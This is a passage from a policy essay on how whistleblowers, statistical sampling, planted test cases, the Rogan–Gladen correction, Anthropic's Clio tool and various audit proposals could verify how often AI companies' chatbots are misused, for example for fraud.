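Penalties have little effect if nobody discovers the false figure, and often only insiders can. In the opening example, if protecting insiders raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter a false figure would fall from $500 million to $100 million. Much of what outsiders know about Meta's and Twitter's measurements came from insiders such as Frances Haugen, Arturo Béjar and Peiter Zatko.

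Haugen and Zatko both complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the agency, and they can receive a share of the penalties. But the law covers misuse figures only when they mislead investors, so an employee who knows that a chatbot's reported fraud rate is wrong would have to explain why the error matters to shareholders.

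SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Larger developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

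An engineer who measures how often people use a chatbot for scams probably isn't protected, because the job doesn't concern critical incidents and the problem isn't catastrophic. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected legal violations to the government, but publishing a misleading misuse figure may not break any law.

Contracts can silence people as well. Until May 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

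### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

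The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

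The two accounts may overlap, because a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. To judge the case, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar disclosures by other employees. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, but it also has a stake in what METR learns.

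The three may well have held the kind of job that SB 53 protects. But METR is not a government authority or part of OpenAI, so the Act doesn't appear to protect disclosures to it, even about a catastrophic risk. To be protected, an employee would have to take the same information to the attorney general, who may have less expertise to judge it.

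## How an outsider could check an AI company's misuse figures

Insiders can expose a false misuse figure only if they learn of it and accept the risk of speaking out. An outside body could instead check an AI company's figures routinely, in five steps:

1. Before anyone looks at the data, the checker writes down what counts as misuse, which customers and dates the figure covers, and whether it counts conversations or accounts.
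2. The checker draws a random sample of all conversations, including those the company never flagged.
3. Reviewers from outside the company label each conversation without knowing whether the company flagged it.
4. The checker plants conversations known to be misuse and records how many of them the reviewers and the company's software catch.
5. The checker publishes the estimate and its range of error, whatever the result.

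No leading AI company appears to have let an outsider do all of this.

### Definitions, samples and planted cases

The definition of misuse has to come before the results, because the count depends on whether it includes refused requests. If 100 people ask a chatbot for scam messages and it refuses 90 of them, there were 100 attempts at misuse but only 10 successes. A company that chose its definition after seeing the results would be tempted to report the 10. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors be free to set their own measures instead of validating ones that the company has picked.

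The checker should also draw the random sample. In the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI, the company drew the sample of ChatGPT conversations, and the two sides still disagree about whether it is sound. A checker could test whether the logs are complete by comparing them with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as customers' bills.

Two reviewers should label each conversation separately. Suppose both label 80 conversations as misuse, and only one labels another 40 that way. The count could be anything from 80 to 120, depending on how the checker settles the disagreements, so it would be better to publish both 80 and 120.

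A checker can measure recall by planting cases of misuse, which avoids searching through hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations for a few missed ones. If the checker plants 200 cases and the company's software flags 80, recall is 40%, give or take about seven percentage points. The checker can enter the cases through ordinary accounts, so the company doesn't recognize them, and subtract them from the totals afterward. Each check needs new cases, since a company could tune its software to catch the old ones.

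Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because a checker may not know which words an experienced fraudster would avoid. Copying cases from real investigations would make the planted ones more realistic, but investigations mostly cover misuse that somebody has already caught.

### Correcting for the software's mistakes

One reviewer spending two minutes on each of 100,000 conversations would need about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A checker may therefore prefer to have software label a large sample and then correct for the software's mistakes.

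Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It is the same correction that applies to estimates of Twitter's bots, but instead of the false-positive rate it uses specificity, the share of harmless cases that a detector leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the Rogan–Gladen formula as:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

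Suppose software flags 0.2% of all conversations and has a specificity of 99.95%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The true misuse rate is then (0.2% − 0.05%) / (recall − 0.05%), where recall is the share of misuse the software catches. That is about 0.38% if recall is 40%, and about 0.19% if recall is 80%. A checker whose planted cases were too easy could measure a recall of 80% when the recall on real misuse was 40%, and would then publish about half the true rate.

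The result depends just as heavily on specificity. The table keeps the flagged rate at 0.2%.

| Specificity | True rate if recall is 40% | True rate if recall is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.48% | 0.24% |
| 99.95% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| 99.90% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| 99.80% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms alone could account for every flag. If specificity were even lower, the formula would give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of scientific reviewers make similar points, and replaces negative results with zero.

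That project tested its software on 94 pairs of dissimilar comments and got 91 right, a specificity of 96.8%. A test of that size would be useless for rare misuse. Even if a test on 10,000 harmless conversations produced only five false alarms, the specificity could be anywhere from about 99.88% to 99.98%. If the software flagged 0.2% of conversations and had a recall of 40%, the true rate of misuse could be anywhere from 0.21% to 0.46%. The published range should include this uncertainty as well as sampling error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by recalculating its estimate 10,000 times, varying both the sample and the error rates.

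*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when recall + specificity − 1 is small, which means the software is barely more likely to flag misuse than to flag a harmless conversation. If the software flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge looked for faults in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. Its recall was only about 20%, and it flagged nothing in one batch that contained faults. A company whose software flags no misuse therefore needs people to read some of the conversations.

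### How many conversations to read

If 0.1% of conversations are misuse, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 cases. By chance alone the number could easily be 80 or 120, so the estimate has a range of roughly ±20%, or 0.08% to 0.12%. The range depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers find:

range ≈ ±2 ÷ √(cases found)

The checker has to read four times as many conversations to halve the range. If misuse occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 would most likely contain no cases, and the checker would need 100 million conversations to find about 100 cases.

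For rarer harms, it makes sense to sample suspicious activity more heavily and give each case found there less weight, as Pinterest does. Suppose 10 million conversations include 1,000 cases of misuse. The 100,000 conversations with the highest risk scores contain 900 of the cases, and the other 9.9 million contain the remaining 100. A plain random sample of 100,000 from all the conversations would find about 10 cases, and the estimate would typically be off by about a third.

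If the checker instead reads 50,000 conversations from each group, reviewers find about 450 cases among the suspicious ones, each counting as two. The typical error falls to about 14%. Most of the remaining error comes from the larger group, where reviewers will probably find one case or none, and each case counts as 198. If they find none, the group could still contain up to about 600 cases. The checker can therefore make a precise estimate of the misuse that the risk score flags, but can set only a loose upper limit on the rest.

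### What a sample of conversations leaves out

Most chatbot users have not agreed to let an outside reviewer read their messages. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditors could see sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company can also remove names and addresses first, but removing too much can make a conversation impossible to judge, as happened with OpenAI's first version of the court sample.

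AI companies agree not to keep some business customers' conversations. If these customers account for 30% of all use and the misuse rate among everyone else is 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.07% if they never misused the product and 0.22% if their rate was 0.5%. A company could narrow this range by running its detector as requests arrive and keeping only the totals, although some contracts may forbid that. Reviewers couldn't reread the conversations afterward, so the checker would have to rely on planted cases.

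Misuse can also involve several accounts. A fraudster might use one account to translate a message, another to write a payment page and a third to draft replies to victims, and a reviewer who saw only one of those conversations might reasonably call it harmless. Sampling groups of linked accounts instead of single conversations would help, if the company can link the accounts. It wouldn't help if the fraudster used a different company's chatbot for each task, unless the companies shared data.

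Even a complete conversation may not reveal what the user intended. A request for a fake email from a bank could come from a thief or from someone training bank staff to spot fakes. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", and the checker should report how often they do. If reviewers find 60 clear cases of misuse and 90 unclear ones among 100,000 conversations, the misuse rate is between 0.06% and 0.15%, before allowing for sampling error.

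None of these checks work for downloadable models, because the developer has no logs to sample. If people banned from a company's chatbot switch to such a model, the company's misuse rate can fall while the harm continues.

### Clio and the privacy problem

Anthropic's tool Clio deals with some of these obstacles by analyzing conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Claude summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the clusters that remain.

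To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no cluster that reached analysts contained private data. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than paying a reviewer for two years. But Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

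When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. A reviewer labeling single conversations would have missed this, because none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them.

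Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for misuse that Anthropic's usual classifiers had missed. A Claude model scored conversations by how concerning they were, and the team compared the scores with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The team picked clusters where the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't measure the classifiers' overall recall. Still, few AI companies have published anything as specific about what their detectors miss.

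The comparison also found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. Both false alarms and missed misuse matter for the Rogan–Gladen correction, but here the team treated the Claude model's scores as the truth. If that model and the classifiers overlook the same kind of misuse, the comparison can't reveal it. Independent reviewers would need to label some of the same conversations to find out.

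Anthropic's Clio is poorly suited to measuring rare misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't determine what a user intended or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Their published results cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

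A larger problem for an outside check is that Anthropic chooses Clio's questions and sample and decides which results to publish. It could hand over some of that control without giving anyone the raw conversations. An auditor could write the question, choose the sample at random, plant test cases and receive the totals directly. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, using an AI tool to analyze information too sensitive to share with auditors. The auditor would still have to confirm that the company ran the agreed software on the complete sample.

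### Who might do the checking

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues, led by the auditing nonprofit AVERI, comes closest to covering misuse counts. It includes deliberate misuse as one of four categories of risk, and auditors would verify a company's claims using non-public information. If Anthropic said that 0.1% of conversations involved fraud, an auditor could check that figure. But the proposal focuses on claims and practices, so a company that published no misuse rate might not have to produce one.

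The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want to limit companies' ability to shop for a lenient auditor, change how auditors are paid, and create a body that audits the auditors. These ideas address the conflict of interest that made the old pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable.

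Companies are about to hire auditors without most of those safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is nonbinding, and the companies have until the end of December to hire external auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House says these auditors will "monitor model safety" (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026), which could include how customers misuse a model, or only how the model itself behaves.

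Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for fees. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart mainly test what models can do and how well their safeguards resist attack. These tests can show that a model can help a hacker, but not how many hackers use it. Governments can also put pressure on their own experts. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American center have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about their independence.

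The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers severe risks, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and calls for model evaluations and reports of serious incidents. It does not appear to require an estimate of how many customers commit fraud. The Digital Services Act may be more useful for estimating fraud, because it lets approved researchers request internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. A researcher could request ChatGPT data in the same way.

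Of the proposals in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would go furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want incident reports and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

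Testing a model before release can't measure what customers do with it afterward. Evaluators who already work inside a company would be well placed to sample its conversations, but Congress would have to give them that task and access to the logs. The bill is not law, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

| Arrangement | Who would check | Main subject | Covers misuse counts? |
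|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI-led proposal | Private auditors | Safety claims and practices | Yes, if the company publishes them |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Model safety and internal controls | Unclear |
| Government institutes | Government staff | Capabilities and safeguards | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies and outside evaluators | Severe risks from models | Serious incidents only |
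| EU Digital Services Act | Auditors hired by the companies, and approved researchers | Risks from ChatGPT's search and perhaps its chats | Possibly, through researchers' requests |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models before use or release | Incident reports only |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Independent verification organizations | Advanced models | Apparently not |

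Independent graders pay little attention to misuse rates either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, but none measures the share of users or conversations involved in misuse. The index credits OpenAI for regularly reporting on malicious uses it has disrupted, but those reports describe individual cases. It also finds that companies' safety plans sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

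Methods for estimating common misuse, such as fraud, already exist. Social networks estimate prevalence from random samples, and the correction for imperfect detection is almost 50 years old. The harder part is getting access to the conversations and agreeing on what counts as misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for federal AI rules because the blueprint's third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that don't yet exist. That objection is serious for audits of whether a future model could cause a catastrophe, but much weaker for audits of common misuse.
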